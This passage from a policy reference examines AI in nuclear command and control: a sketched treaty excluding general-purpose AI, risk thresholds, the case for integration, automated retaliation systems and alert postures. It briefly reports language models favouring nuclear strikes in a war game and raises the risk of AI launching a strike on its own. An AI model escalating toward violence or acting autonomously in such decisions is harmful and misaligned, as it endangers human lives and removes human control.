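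The framework's prohibitions mostly concern hostile acts, such as poisoning another state's data or launching cyberattacks on its NC3, but they also cover AI that might start a pre-emptive strike by itself. The two groups hope talks could lead to a common understanding on "not using the most dangerous systems", without specifying which ones. They also give a good reason for a broader rule. Even if every state kept AI out of its nuclear command functions, they write, the officials who brief the leader would still use it to gather their material.

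Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command. Jiang proposed red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. These proposals limit what AI may do without a human, so they would not stop a language model from briefing a president. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed them.

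Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same phrase to justify different amounts of autonomy. But Jiang says in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that researchers need to study more real military uses of AI before they can define the phrase in practice.

### A safety threshold instead of a ban

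Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, agree that keeping a human in the loop is not enough, but they explicitly reject excluding certain types of frontier AI as a solution. They argue that both rules create a false sense of security because neither is guaranteed to bring the risk of accidental launch below any particular level. They want states to agree on a maximum risk, such as a 1 in 10 million chance of accidental nuclear launch per year, and let each state decide how to meet it.

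The idea comes from the regulation of civil nuclear power. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a reactor accident should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. Engineers estimate such risks with event trees, which start with a fault and follow each way the safeguards could catch or miss it. They multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in an accident, then add the results.

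In an example with invented figures, a warning model gives a false warning once every ten years. Redundant systems miss the error once in 1,000 times, human operators miss it once in 100, and a leader who receives the false warning launches once in ten. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10 million. If automation bias makes the operators miss one error in five, the risk is 20 times higher, even though there is still a human in the loop. The calculation has an advantage over the pledge because it includes how well people check the machine.

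The figures are hard to find. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets the limit would take about 30 million years of accident-free operation, so engineers would have to estimate each step separately. Multiplying those estimates works only if the safeguards fail independently, which is unlikely if they rely on the same model. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high.

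Saltini and Pan's approach is closer to exclusion than it first appears. They note that civil regulators kept some fixed requirements where they could not define objective performance criteria. Excluding general-purpose AI could be such a requirement, which states would keep until someone can estimate the risk. Saltini and Pan also object that fixed rules are very hard to verify for software, but a foreign inspector would find it even harder to verify a risk estimate, which depends on how the whole command system works.

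The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* also favours assessing the risk of particular uses. Its examples include improving early warning, which might give leaders more time, and tracking other countries' nuclear forces, which might start an arms race.

### An illustrative agreement

The following text is this reference's own sketch of an exclusion treaty. No government or organisation has proposed it.

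- Article 1 (prohibition). No party shall operate general-purpose AI in its strategic core, or connect such AI to it, in peace or in war. Humans alone shall decide on the use of nuclear weapons.
- Article 2 (definitions). "General-purpose AI" means a model trained on broad data that takes open-ended input and can do many kinds of task, and any system built on such a model, even if its operator restricts it to one task. "Strategic core" means the systems with which a party detects and assesses a missile attack, prepares and presents options for nuclear use, transmits nuclear orders, and plans, targets and delivers nuclear strikes.
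- Article 3 (permitted uses). A party may use a bounded system in its strategic core after testing it across its whole range of inputs. It may use general-purpose AI outside the core. It may also use such AI to write software for the core, if the finished program is a bounded system and passes the same tests.
- Article 4 (separation). Each party shall keep the networks of its strategic core physically separate from networks that run general-purpose AI. Information that such AI has produced or selected may enter the core only after an officer has checked it against the original sources, and it shall carry a label stating its origin.
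- Article 5 (notification). Each year, each party shall give the others a confidential list of the functions that AI performs in its strategic core and the kind of system used for each. It shall inform them at once if it finds general-purpose AI in its core, or if AI under its control enters another party's core.
- Article 6 (review). The parties shall meet every two years, or within 60 days if any party asks, to review the definitions. By unanimous decision they may permit a specified system for a specified function. The prohibition stays in force until they do.
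- Article 7 (withdrawal). A party may withdraw twelve months after giving the others written notice and its reasons. The agreement binds it until then.

Article 1 applies even when a human approves everything the model produces, which is the main difference from the existing pledges. It has to apply in war because commanders will most want a model's speed then. It bans operating or connecting a model but not research, so a state could still test one on copied data in a laboratory.

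The words in Article 2 about restricting a system to one task prevent an armed force from declaring a language model a bounded system just because it has a single fixed instruction, such as "summarise this warning report". But they also raise the question of whether a small model trained on a large model's output counts as "built on" it, and the parties would have to settle where a bounded system ends. The second definition explicitly includes preparing and presenting options because the narrower pledges omit that stage. It leaves out conventional and cyber attacks on nuclear forces, which a wider definition of the core would include.

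Article 3 is necessary because missile warning already relies on software, and no state would sign a treaty that seemed to require switching it off. Under Kimball's proposal, the parties would make an exception for targeting and forbid even bounded AI there. The provision on writing code requires tests of the finished program, because programmers use language models and a ban on any program that a model had helped to write would be almost impossible to follow.

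The Future of Life Institute's framework puts an air gap between the launch command and the warning and decision-support systems, whereas Article 4 of the sketch puts all of these inside the core and air-gaps the core from everything else. Under Article 4, a headquarters that serves both conventional and nuclear forces would need two sets of networks, which would be expensive.

The weakest part of the sketch is probably how Article 4 handles information from outside. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise intercepted messages and send the summary to a warning centre. Banning such material completely could deprive the centre of useful intelligence, but allowing it brings back the supervision problem the treaty is supposed to solve. Requiring a check against the original sources is a compromise that should work fairly well for a report an analyst has hours to prepare,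 but badly for one that has to arrive within minutes.

A defector or an intelligence service could expose a false entry in the annual Article 5 list more easily than a broken general promise of human control, though the list would not prove that a state was complying. To compile the list, governments would also have to find out what they are using. According to the Future of Life Institute's framework, each of the five recognised nuclear powers lacks internal clarity about how AI might enter nuclear command. Kimball makes a related suggestion, that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts.

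Governments worried about being trapped by a bad rule would insist on a withdrawal clause like Article 7. In a missile treaty, a notice period warns other states before a departing state can build many more missiles. It does less for software, because a state could have a model ready and install it on the day the notice expires. Separating the networks helps a little, since rebuilding the connections takes longer than installing a program. Otherwise, the twelve months' notice mainly gives the parties time to negotiate and prepare.

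### Declaration, bilateral accord or treaty

A political declaration is the quickest form of agreement because leaders can issue one without a vote in parliament, whereas an American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. In its framework, the Future of Life Institute uses as a model the January 2022 joint statement in which the five recognised nuclear powers committed to avoiding nuclear war, and suggests that the UN Security Council could endorse a new statement on AI. A declaration can be worded precisely, so it could include the definitions and the prohibition from the sketch.

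Governments can change a declaration as easily as they make one. Kimball points to the American-led political declaration on military AI of 2023, whose original draft contained the broad 2022 promise of human control. The published version omits it. States might also be reluctant to spend heavily on separating their networks in return for a rival's statement of intent.

A bilateral accord between the United States and China would build on talks already under way. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, report that US officials announced plans for an AI incident line before Trump and Xi's September summit in Washington, which ended without a formal AI agreement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, discusses these contacts as confidence-building, which generally means voluntary steps that reduce misreading without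 limiting forces. An exclusion accord would go much further, because each side would have to give up a kind of software. The two governments are also organised differently, according to The Straits Times, with AI a formal responsibility of the arms control department in China's foreign ministry but spread across several agencies in Washington.

The United States and Russia have the largest arsenals and more experience checking each other's forces. But Russia has complained about undefined terms in agreements on military AI, so it might insist on long negotiations over Article 2. Officials may also give the subject little time. Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that people who work on nuclear weapons tend to ask why they should take on AI when they have so many other problems.

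Any two-party accord leaves out states whose systems affect its signatories. The United States shares NORAD with Canada, so an American promise about early warning would have to cover Canadian officers and equipment too. China might ask why Britain and France, American allies with their own nuclear weapons, should be free to use AI that China has given up. An accord between Washington and Beijing would also do nothing about a false alarm in India or Pakistan.

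A multilateral treaty could include all nine nuclear-armed states and the non-nuclear states that host radars or command posts. The Rome Declaration favours this form. It would be the most complete option but is the least likely in the near future, since no nuclear-armed state voted even for the non-binding resolution 80/23. Kimball, though discussing arms reductions more generally, says that talks between the United States and Russia or China might produce results faster than a negotiation among five countries with very different forces. States without nuclear weapons would add political pressure but have no nuclear command systems of their own to restrict.

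A bilateral accord with precise definitions, open to other states later, looks like the most practical of the three. It involves fewer secrets and fewer vetoes than a multilateral treaty, and each side gets a specific commitment in return for its own. If the United States and China were unwilling to make it legally binding, they could issue the same articles as matching declarations. Declarations would be easier to abandon, but the two governments would still have to agree on what they were excluding.

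### Shutting out safer systems

Technology changes faster than treaties, so a ban that makes sense in 2026 might later exclude tools that would improve on existing practice. A president facing a missile attack may have only a few minutes to decide how to respond. In the New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Christopher Ford suggests that an AI tool could help the president compare the military effects and civilian casualties of different responses more carefully than is possible today, even if the result was still worse than days of human advice. An exclusion treaty would forbid this tool if it used a general-purpose model.

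A treaty could not easily permit the benefits without the risks. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) describes many of them as heavily interconnected because they come from the same technical features. Open-ended input is one such feature.

The review clause, Article 6, is meant to answer this objection. A state that believed a new system was safe could ask the others to permit it for one function, such as translating messages from an ally, without reopening the whole treaty. The state would first run the system outside the core, on copies of real warning data, and compare the results with those of the existing software and staff. The parties could use common testing standards like those the Future of Life Institute's framework recommends, or set a maximum accident risk, as Saltini and Pan suggest. General-purpose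 AI would stay excluded until its supporters had shown that it made an accident less likely.

If the parties can't agree, the prohibition in the sketch continues, so any party can block a change. A government might do this because it doubted the tests or didn't want its rival to have better planning tools. The alternative is a ban that expires after, say, ten years unless every party renews it. That would remove the veto, but it would also encourage states to develop systems for the day the ban ended, and a single party could end the ban by refusing to renew it. The sketch accepts the risk of keeping out a good system for too long because it assumes that existing warning and command systems are safe enough to rely on in the meantime.

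## The view that more AI would make nuclear forces safer

An exclusion treaty makes sense only if existing warning and command systems are safe enough without general-purpose AI, and supporters of integration doubt that they are. Sensors produce more data than officers can read, tired people make mistakes, and a crew may have only minutes to tell an attack from a technical fault. If AI could help the crew make that judgment, excluding it would be more dangerous than allowing it.

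Most supporters still want a human to make the launch decision. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy in the Biden administration, says he suggested in mid-2021 that the United States renounce AI for nuclear decision-making. But he told ChinaTalk that people who extend this to "no AI in NC3" are "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI has to be present throughout the system and will greatly improve early warning.

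### More data, fewer mistakes, more time

Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that analysts may be unable to process the growing flow of satellite, radar and intelligence data fast enough in a crisis. Software could sort some of this data. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile. Another program could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier ones. Software could also look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

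Software that confirms a missile warning sooner gives the leader longer to think, since the missile's flight time stays the same. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, called this extra time "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. It is even better if the software exposes a false alarm early, because the leader then has no decision to make. But a government could use the saved minutes to launch faster.

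Supporters also argue that forgoing AI can make a state less stable. Chen and Zhu's worry about mobile launchers also applies to missile submarines, which Lin warns an opponent might be able to find with AI and better sensors. A country whose forces could be found this way would be more ready to fire on warning, and if it had given up AI in its own warning system, it would be judging those warnings with older tools. In August 2024, Cotton raised the related concern that China and Russia may not share the American ban on letting AI authorise nuclear operations (The Washington Times, 2024).

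The submarine example is a problem for a treaty limited to nuclear command, because conventional forces would still be free to hunt submarines with AI. But it doesn't follow that the threatened country needs a language model in its warning centre. Quieter submarines, or a treaty that also covered submarine tracking, would deal with the threat more directly.

### What Strategic Command wants

Cotton (2024) said in *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* that STRATCOM was developing AI tools to help leaders respond to complex, time-sensitive situations. He said that humans would lead the process and that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* reports that he said a few weeks later that his headquarters would never have a WOPR, the computer that controls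 American nuclear weapons in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

Much of Cotton's speech was about more ordinary problems. Incompatible formats made it hard for his staff to use all their data, new systems took a long time to get security approval, and people still typed in information by hand. Common formats and faster approvals would help with these problems whether or not STRATCOM bought any AI. He also asked for research into unexpected behaviour by AI models, errors that cascade from one model to another, and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". So he recognised that AI could influence a nuclear decision without having the authority to make it.

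He was much less clear about the decision-support tools. 404 Media's *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* criticised the military for relying on "vague buzzwords", and he didn't say in the speech what kind of model the tools would use or what they would show a leader. Air Force and Space Force officers were more specific in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. They want AI to speed up decisions, get orders through quickly and securely, process intelligence, and help with maintenance and logistics. They also said humans must be in the loop "or at least on" it. Having a human only on the loop is weaker than the American pledge to keep one in the loop.

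Admiral Richard Correll, who leads STRATCOM, said in August 2026 that the United States could no longer assume military dominance, and he described AI and autonomy as among the technologies changing the strategic threat (GovCIO Media & Research, *Stratcom Commander*). This explains why STRATCOM is under pressure to adopt AI, but a tool that helps the United States keep up with its rivals could still make an accidental launch more likely.

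### Weighing one use at a time

Lin, a Stanford security researcher, thinks governments should judge each proposed use of AI in nuclear command separately. His article in the *Texas National Security Review* describes a range of possible uses, from letting AI make the launch decision, which he considers absurd, to letting a word processor complete a staff officer's sentence, which is uncontroversial. Most serious proposals fall between these extremes.

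He gives six conditions that make a use less risky. Mistakes should do little harm, and companies should already be doing something similar. People should have time to review the output and a clear right answer to compare it with. The rest of the system should keep working if the AI fails, and independent safeguards should be able to limit the damage.

Predictive maintenance does well on these tests. Airlines and factories have similar tools, a mechanic can inspect the part, and a wrong prediction usually wastes only some time and money. Planning a cruise missile's route before a conflict has much higher stakes, but planners have time to check it. For the same reason, Lin prefers AI that helps choose targets in advance over AI that chooses them during an attack. Recommending a course of action does badly because it often involves guessing an enemy's intentions, and staff may never learn whether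 the guess was right.

Lin also describes uses that could strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously evaluates the people who work with nuclear weapons, looking for money troubles, drug use, crime and mental health problems. AI could go through this information and flag items for a human to review. It could also help guards identify authorised staff, for example by the way they walk. Both uses would help keep weapons away from people who shouldn't have them, without giving AI any part in deciding on a launch.

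He says the six conditions have no common scale, but that a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. This could mislead a government that only counts them. A program that drafts strike options for the president might have commercial equivalents, and staff might be able to work without it. It would still fail two conditions that matter far more here, because its mistakes could do great harm and its task has no right answer. The conditions are more useful for finding a proposal's weak points than for scoring it.

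Lin prefers national self-restraint to a treaty because he doubts that anyone could verify a ban. But his approach gives little support to the broad claim that more AI would make nuclear forces safer, because his case for maintenance software has no bearing on whether a language model should brief the president.

### Automatic retaliation

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made a much more extreme proposal in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, might soon leave a president too little time to respond. They said the United States might therefore need an AI system that detects an attack, chooses a response from options the president has already approved, and directs the forces to carry it out.

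They presented this as one of four possible answers. The United States could also build forces better able to survive a first strike, attack first when intelligence showed an enemy preparing to strike, or place missiles near its rivals to push them into arms control talks. They admitted that AI has had many failures and said their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, not which remedy the government chose.

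*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, their follow-up in War on the Rocks five years later, explained the system in more detail. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy, hoping to deter an attack.

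The manual mode addresses a real weakness. Lowther and McGiffin say presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises, so a president might face these choices for the first time during an attack. Practising in peacetime would help, but it doesn't require AI.

In the automatic mode, the system would pass on an assessment only if several algorithms of different designs agreed on it, and a human would step in if they disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that the holes don't line up. But algorithms that learn from the same missile tests and simulations could make the same mistake. And if they disagreed just after an attack, the attack might already have killed the people who could step in.

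It is also unclear whether their plan would satisfy the wording of the human-control pledges. Lowther and McGiffin could argue that the president had made the decision in advance, by choosing the responses and turning on automatic mode. But no human would decide whether a particular warning was real or whether the chosen response still made sense. An earlier reply in War on the Rocks called their 2019 proposal "a recipe for disaster" and said it overestimated both the nuclear threat and the usefulness of automated systems.

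None of this requires general-purpose AI. In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin thought a narrow system would be easier to build than a general one, because a machine can't learn nuclear war by repeated practice as it can learn the board game Go. In the follow-up they said they opposed general AI, by which they seem to have meant a machine with broad, humanlike intelligence. Only a treaty's separate rule on human decisions would stop their proposal, as with Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario.

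### Perimeter and the fear of decapitation

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, in case an American attack killed its leaders or cut them off from their forces, which strategists call decapitation. Public accounts agree on this purpose but differ on what role humans have in it.

According to War on the Rocks, Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it could not reach the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to the lower-level official operating it, so a human still made the final decision. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) likewise calls the system "semiautomated". An essay republished as Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a more automatic system, in which sensors detecting nuclear flashes and a surge in radioactivity would trigger the launch of all remaining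 Soviet missiles.

Lowther and McGiffin's articles add that Perimeter became automated once Soviet leaders gave the order, and that it launched special missiles that transmitted codes to the nuclear forces. These details could be consistent with an official being involved midway through the process, but they don't prove it.

Even less is known about the present system. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was on "combat duty", and a former commander said in 2018 that Russia had improved it. Neither remark shows whether an officer can still stop a launch.

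A state that fears decapitation has a sensible reason to want a system like Perimeter. If its leaders trust the system to retaliate for them, they can wait to see whether warheads land, whereas leaders who believe that their deaths would prevent retaliation have to consider launching on an uncertain warning. Because of the system, an enemy may also conclude that killing the leadership would achieve nothing.

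Automation reduces the pressure to launch early, but it also creates a new way to launch by mistake, because the system must correctly recognise a nuclear attack after losing contact with the leadership. A mistake is less likely to cause a launch if a human operator has the final say, but that person may be cut off from everyone who could explain what has happened.

ChinaTalk's introduction to its discussion with McGuire and Pranay Vaddi says Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States doesn't. Even if that is right, Russia would need a reliable way to pass on launch authority, which is not a task for a language model.

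### The Pentagon, Anthropic and missile defence

A dispute over missile defence gives the clearest public evidence that Pentagon leaders want freedom to use general-purpose AI in strategic defence. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December 2025 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to suppose that hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. Michael asked whether the company would refuse to help because it barred the use of its models in autonomous weapons.

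People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every contract draft the company had proposed allowed missile defence. According to a Washington Post account, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), the question involved an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting took place in January.

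According to The Republic, Michael later gave his own version on a podcast. In his example, the military had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile and needed AI for Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence programme. He said Anthropic had offered exceptions for that case and for defence against drone swarms, but he could not predict every use for the next 20 years. The Pentagon therefore demanded permission for "all lawful use".

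Michael's account supports Anthropic's claim that it was willing to allow missile defence, though it doesn't settle what Amodei said when first asked. The disagreement was mainly about who should decide on future uses. After the talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's model, Claude, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. By then, Claude was part of classified systems the military had used in the Iran war. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that defence leaders had been struck by how indispensable Anthropic was and by the risk of losing access.

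This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose model can intercept a missile. Shooting one down requires picking out the target, predicting its path and guiding an interceptor, which are all specialised tasks. A large language model might help engineers write the software or help officers coordinate a defence, but Michael's 90 seconds would leave little time for a written assessment.

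Amodei's position shows that people's tolerance for error depends on the task. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) quotes him as writing that current frontier AI is "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". But Albergotti writes that Amodei was willing to let Claude automate missile defence. Michael argued that an autonomous interceptor is low-risk because it operates in space and only has to hit an incoming weapon. That is true if it identifies the weapon correctly. Lin warns that if an AI attacked satellites in a conventional war, the other side could see a threat to its nuclear forces, especially if the satellites served both conventional and nuclear forces. An interceptor that hit the wrong object could cause the same fear.

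The Pentagon told The Washington Post that a human would stay in the loop for every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. That promise does not cover non-nuclear interceptors, so the military could automate them without breaking it.

### Which benefits need a general-purpose model?

A bounded system could provide most of the benefits that supporters describe. The table gives a judgement on each benefit, based on the inputs and outputs the software would need.

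| Claimed benefit | Could a bounded system supply it? |
|---|---|
| Rejecting false missile tracks | Yes, from speed, shape and altitude |
| Comparing a launch with earlier infrared recordings | Yes |
| Finding faulty sensors | Yes |
| Predicting when parts will fail | Yes |
| Sending orders through a damaged network | Yes |
| Guiding an interceptor | Probably, with several specialised programs |
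| Matching an attack to a response chosen in advance | Yes, though an unexpected attack might fit none of them |
| Combining sensor data with written intelligence | Only the sensor data |
| Summarising varied reports and drafting new options | No |

The Federation of American Scientists says that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. The exclusion treaty would let states keep any of this AI that passed its tests.

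General-purpose models offer an added benefit in work that involves reading and writing. During a long crisis, a model could search thousands of intelligence reports for evidence that an enemy's troop movement was only an exercise. This could matter a great deal if Lin is right that nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to start with a surprise nuclear attack. Analysts would have hours or days to check the model's work, and they could do much of this work outside the strategic core, as the sketch treaty allows.

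The case that more AI would make nuclear forces safer is harder to make once a warning arrives and nobody has time to check an AI summary properly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that several leading language models quickly favoured nuclear strikes in a war game at King's College London, which is another reason to be careful about letting them draft response options.

Supporters could reply that a general-purpose model might catch a false alarm that a bounded system would miss. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin says an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have classified it as a real attack, because a realistic tape imitates the data from one. A model that could also read exercise schedules and diplomatic reports might flag the attack as implausible. This is a good reason to test such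 models on past cases outside the core. But there are simpler remedies, such as keeping training data off operational computers, and officers can ask whether an exercise is under way.

Faster software is most useful to a country that plans to launch before enemy warheads arrive. Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 2025 that the United States should keep its land-based missiles at their current level of alert. Lin points out that getting rid of missiles vulnerable to a first strike would reduce a country's need to launch on warning, making errors in the warning system less dangerous. Lowther and McGiffin make a similar point about forces that could survive an attack, though they warn that waiting could mean accepting many American deaths before the president responded.

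## The view that alert postures are the real danger

Supporters and opponents of AI in nuclear command both worry about how little time a president would have during a missile attack. Other critics argue that governments made this time short by planning to launch before enemy warheads land, and that these plans now create the demand for faster software. If they are right, a ban on general-purpose AI would leave the cause of that demand in place. Military planners would still need answers within minutes and would look for another kind of program to supply them.

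### Twelve minutes

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), US sensors would detect a launch within three minutes. Officers at the warning centre would then have three or four minutes to decide whether the warning was genuine. Senior commanders would confer and brief the president for no more than a minute, and the president would have at most 12 minutes to choose a response. In two past false alarms, the officers reportedly took eight minutes to interpret confusing data, and the military relieved them of duty.

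General Lee Butler, who led Strategic Air Command in the early 1990s, said that planners had "built a construct that powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". The Carnegie Endowment (2019) adds that a president short of time might instead fail to respond to a real attack.

The best evidence that short deadlines lead to automation comes from supporters of automation. Lowther and McGiffin based their case for automatic retaliation on the shrinking time to detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct the forces. That deadline applies mainly to plans to launch on warning. Shanahan notes that such plans may leave leaders only minutes, while in other scenarios they may have days or weeks.

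Past false alarms also support the critics. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported five American missiles. Checks showed that the satellite was working, so procedure required the officer in charge to report an attack. He reported a false alarm instead, partly because he doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had caused the alert. In 1995, a Russian computer identified a Norwegian research rocket as an American Trident missile because its speed and altitude were similar. General-purpose AI had no part in either mistake, so banning it would have prevented neither. If the Soviet Union had planned to wait for actual explosions, much less would have depended on one officer's judgement.

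But fast launch plans explain only some of the interest in AI. The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote in 2016 that China stored its warheads separately from its missiles, yet Chinese analysts have shown strong interest in AI for command and decision-making. American commanders also want AI for maintenance and sorting data, and they would still want it for those tasks if the president had a week to decide whether to launch.

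### How much time each remedy adds

The most direct remedy is to end launch on warning. According to War on the Rocks, the United States adopted its version, called launch under attack, in 1979. A president could remove it from the war plans without altering any missiles. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, suggest ordering the military to plan and practise for retaliation over several days. Some submarines would stay on alert so the president could safely wait to confirm who had attacked and on what scale.

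De-alerting goes further, using physical or procedural steps to make a launch take longer. The table gives published estimates. Its sources include Global Zero, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, and *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a 2012 study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

| Step | Time then needed to launch | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming missiles at the open ocean (de-targeting) | Minutes | UNIDIR |
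| Disabling US silo missiles with a safety switch (safing) | Half a day to two days for the whole force | Union of Concerned Scientists |
| Taking bombers off alert and storing their weapons separately | Up to 24 hours | Union of Concerned Scientists |
| Putting missile submarines on "modified alert" | 24 to 72 hours | Global Zero |
| Storing warheads centrally, apart from their missiles | Days to weeks | UNIDIR |

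Safing uses equipment that every American silo already has. Maintenance crews flip a switch that stops a launch command from igniting the missile's first-stage motor, but the launch crew can still monitor the missile. In 1991, maintenance crews safed 450 older missiles within two days. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, estimated that they could safe a force of that size in about half a day and reverse the process just as fast. These times are for the whole force, and the first missile could be ready to launch again as soon as a maintenance crew reached its silo.

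De-targeting adds almost no time to a launch because crews can reload the target coordinates within minutes. Its value is that a missile launched by accident would probably land in the sea. STRATCOM accepted the idea in the 1990s because it was easy to reverse and left the missiles on alert.

The other two remedies are promises about when a state would use nuclear weapons. Under no first use, a state pledges not to use them unless an enemy has done so first. Under sole purpose, it declares that they exist only to deter nuclear attack, not conventional, chemical or biological attack. Neither promise adds a set amount of time. A state could even launch on warning and claim that it had kept its no-first-use pledge because the enemy had launched first. These promises help mainly by making a rival less afraid of a surprise attack, if the rival believes them. The Soviet Union adopted no-first-use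 policies at various times in the 1970s and 1980s, and UNIDIR notes that Western governments were sceptical of them.

### Who wants the postures changed

In its September 2026 editorial, the Arms Control Association urged nuclear-armed states to move away from "postures that call for prompt retaliatory nuclear counterattack" and to adopt sole-purpose policies. It didn't say how much time this should give a leader to decide. It also asked for a commitment to human control and for limits on AI-enabled escalation, so it regards AI as a danger in itself as well as a symptom of those postures.

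In 2015, Global Zero's *Hair-Trigger Alert* called on the United States and Russia to end launch on warning immediately and take 20 per cent of their nuclear forces off high alert within a year. Retired General James Cartwright, a former head of STRATCOM, led the commission behind the proposal. He had also chaired the group behind a 2012 report that called for postures giving leaders 24 to 72 hours to assess a threat.

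India has put forward a UN resolution called Reducing Nuclear Danger since 1998. It asks states to review their nuclear doctrines and to de-alert and de-target their weapons, according to ANI, an Indian news agency. News India Times reported that India renewed its call for support in an October 2026 speech, in which it also supported having humans make decisions on nuclear use. In 2016, the Union of Concerned Scientists listed India among the countries that store warheads and delivery systems separately, so India was asking others to do something it already did.

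The broadest criticism comes from states that reject nuclear weapons altogether. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, bans having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Its 75 parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. According to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, they warned that AI in nuclear command and early warning "could elevate the risks" and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Jiji Press reported that they also challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies".

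All nine nuclear-armed states, including India, boycotted the conference. Another 26 countries that had signed the treaty attended, as did 46 observers, but Jiji Press' *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕* reported that Japan and the NATO members stayed away. Belgium, Germany and Norway had observed the parties' 2023 meeting, according to Kyodo's *Nuclear arms ban treaty confab warns of 'existential threat to humanity'*. The declaration is therefore weak evidence that states relying on nuclear weapons for protection are changing their minds.

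### Would an AI rule make deterrence look safe?

Supporters of abolition have reason to be wary of an AI treaty. If the nuclear powers agreed to keep language models out of their command centres, they could present their arsenals as responsibly managed while hundreds of missiles stayed ready to launch. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons rejected the idea that anyone can manage nuclear arsenals responsibly. She was speaking about nuclear weapons in general, but her objection easily extends to an AI treaty.

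The ban treaty's parties evidently don't think this worry rules out interim measures, since they asked for human control and condemned deterrence in the same declaration. The General Assembly made a similar compromise in resolution 80/23, demanding human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Negotiators of an AI treaty could copy that phrase, which might satisfy some abolitionists without obliging anyone to disarm.

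If AI, or a ban on unreliable AI, made false alarms rarer, governments could also have a reason to keep launch on warning. Officials could argue that the policy was no longer so dangerous, and they might be right about the risk from each warning. But a president who launched in response to one of the remaining false alarms would still start a nuclear war.

### The race back to alert

The usual official objection to de-alerting is that it could make a crisis more dangerous. If relations collapsed between two countries that had stored their warheads, each might begin putting them back on its missiles, or suspect the other of doing so in secret. Whichever finished first would have a brief chance to destroy the other's missiles on the ground. The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review gave this reason for keeping its missiles on alert, warning of giving an adversary "the incentive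 to attack before 're-alerting' was complete". In 1998, Britain said that storing its submarines' warheads ashore could force a government into "earlier and hastier decision making", the reverse of what de-alerting is meant to achieve.

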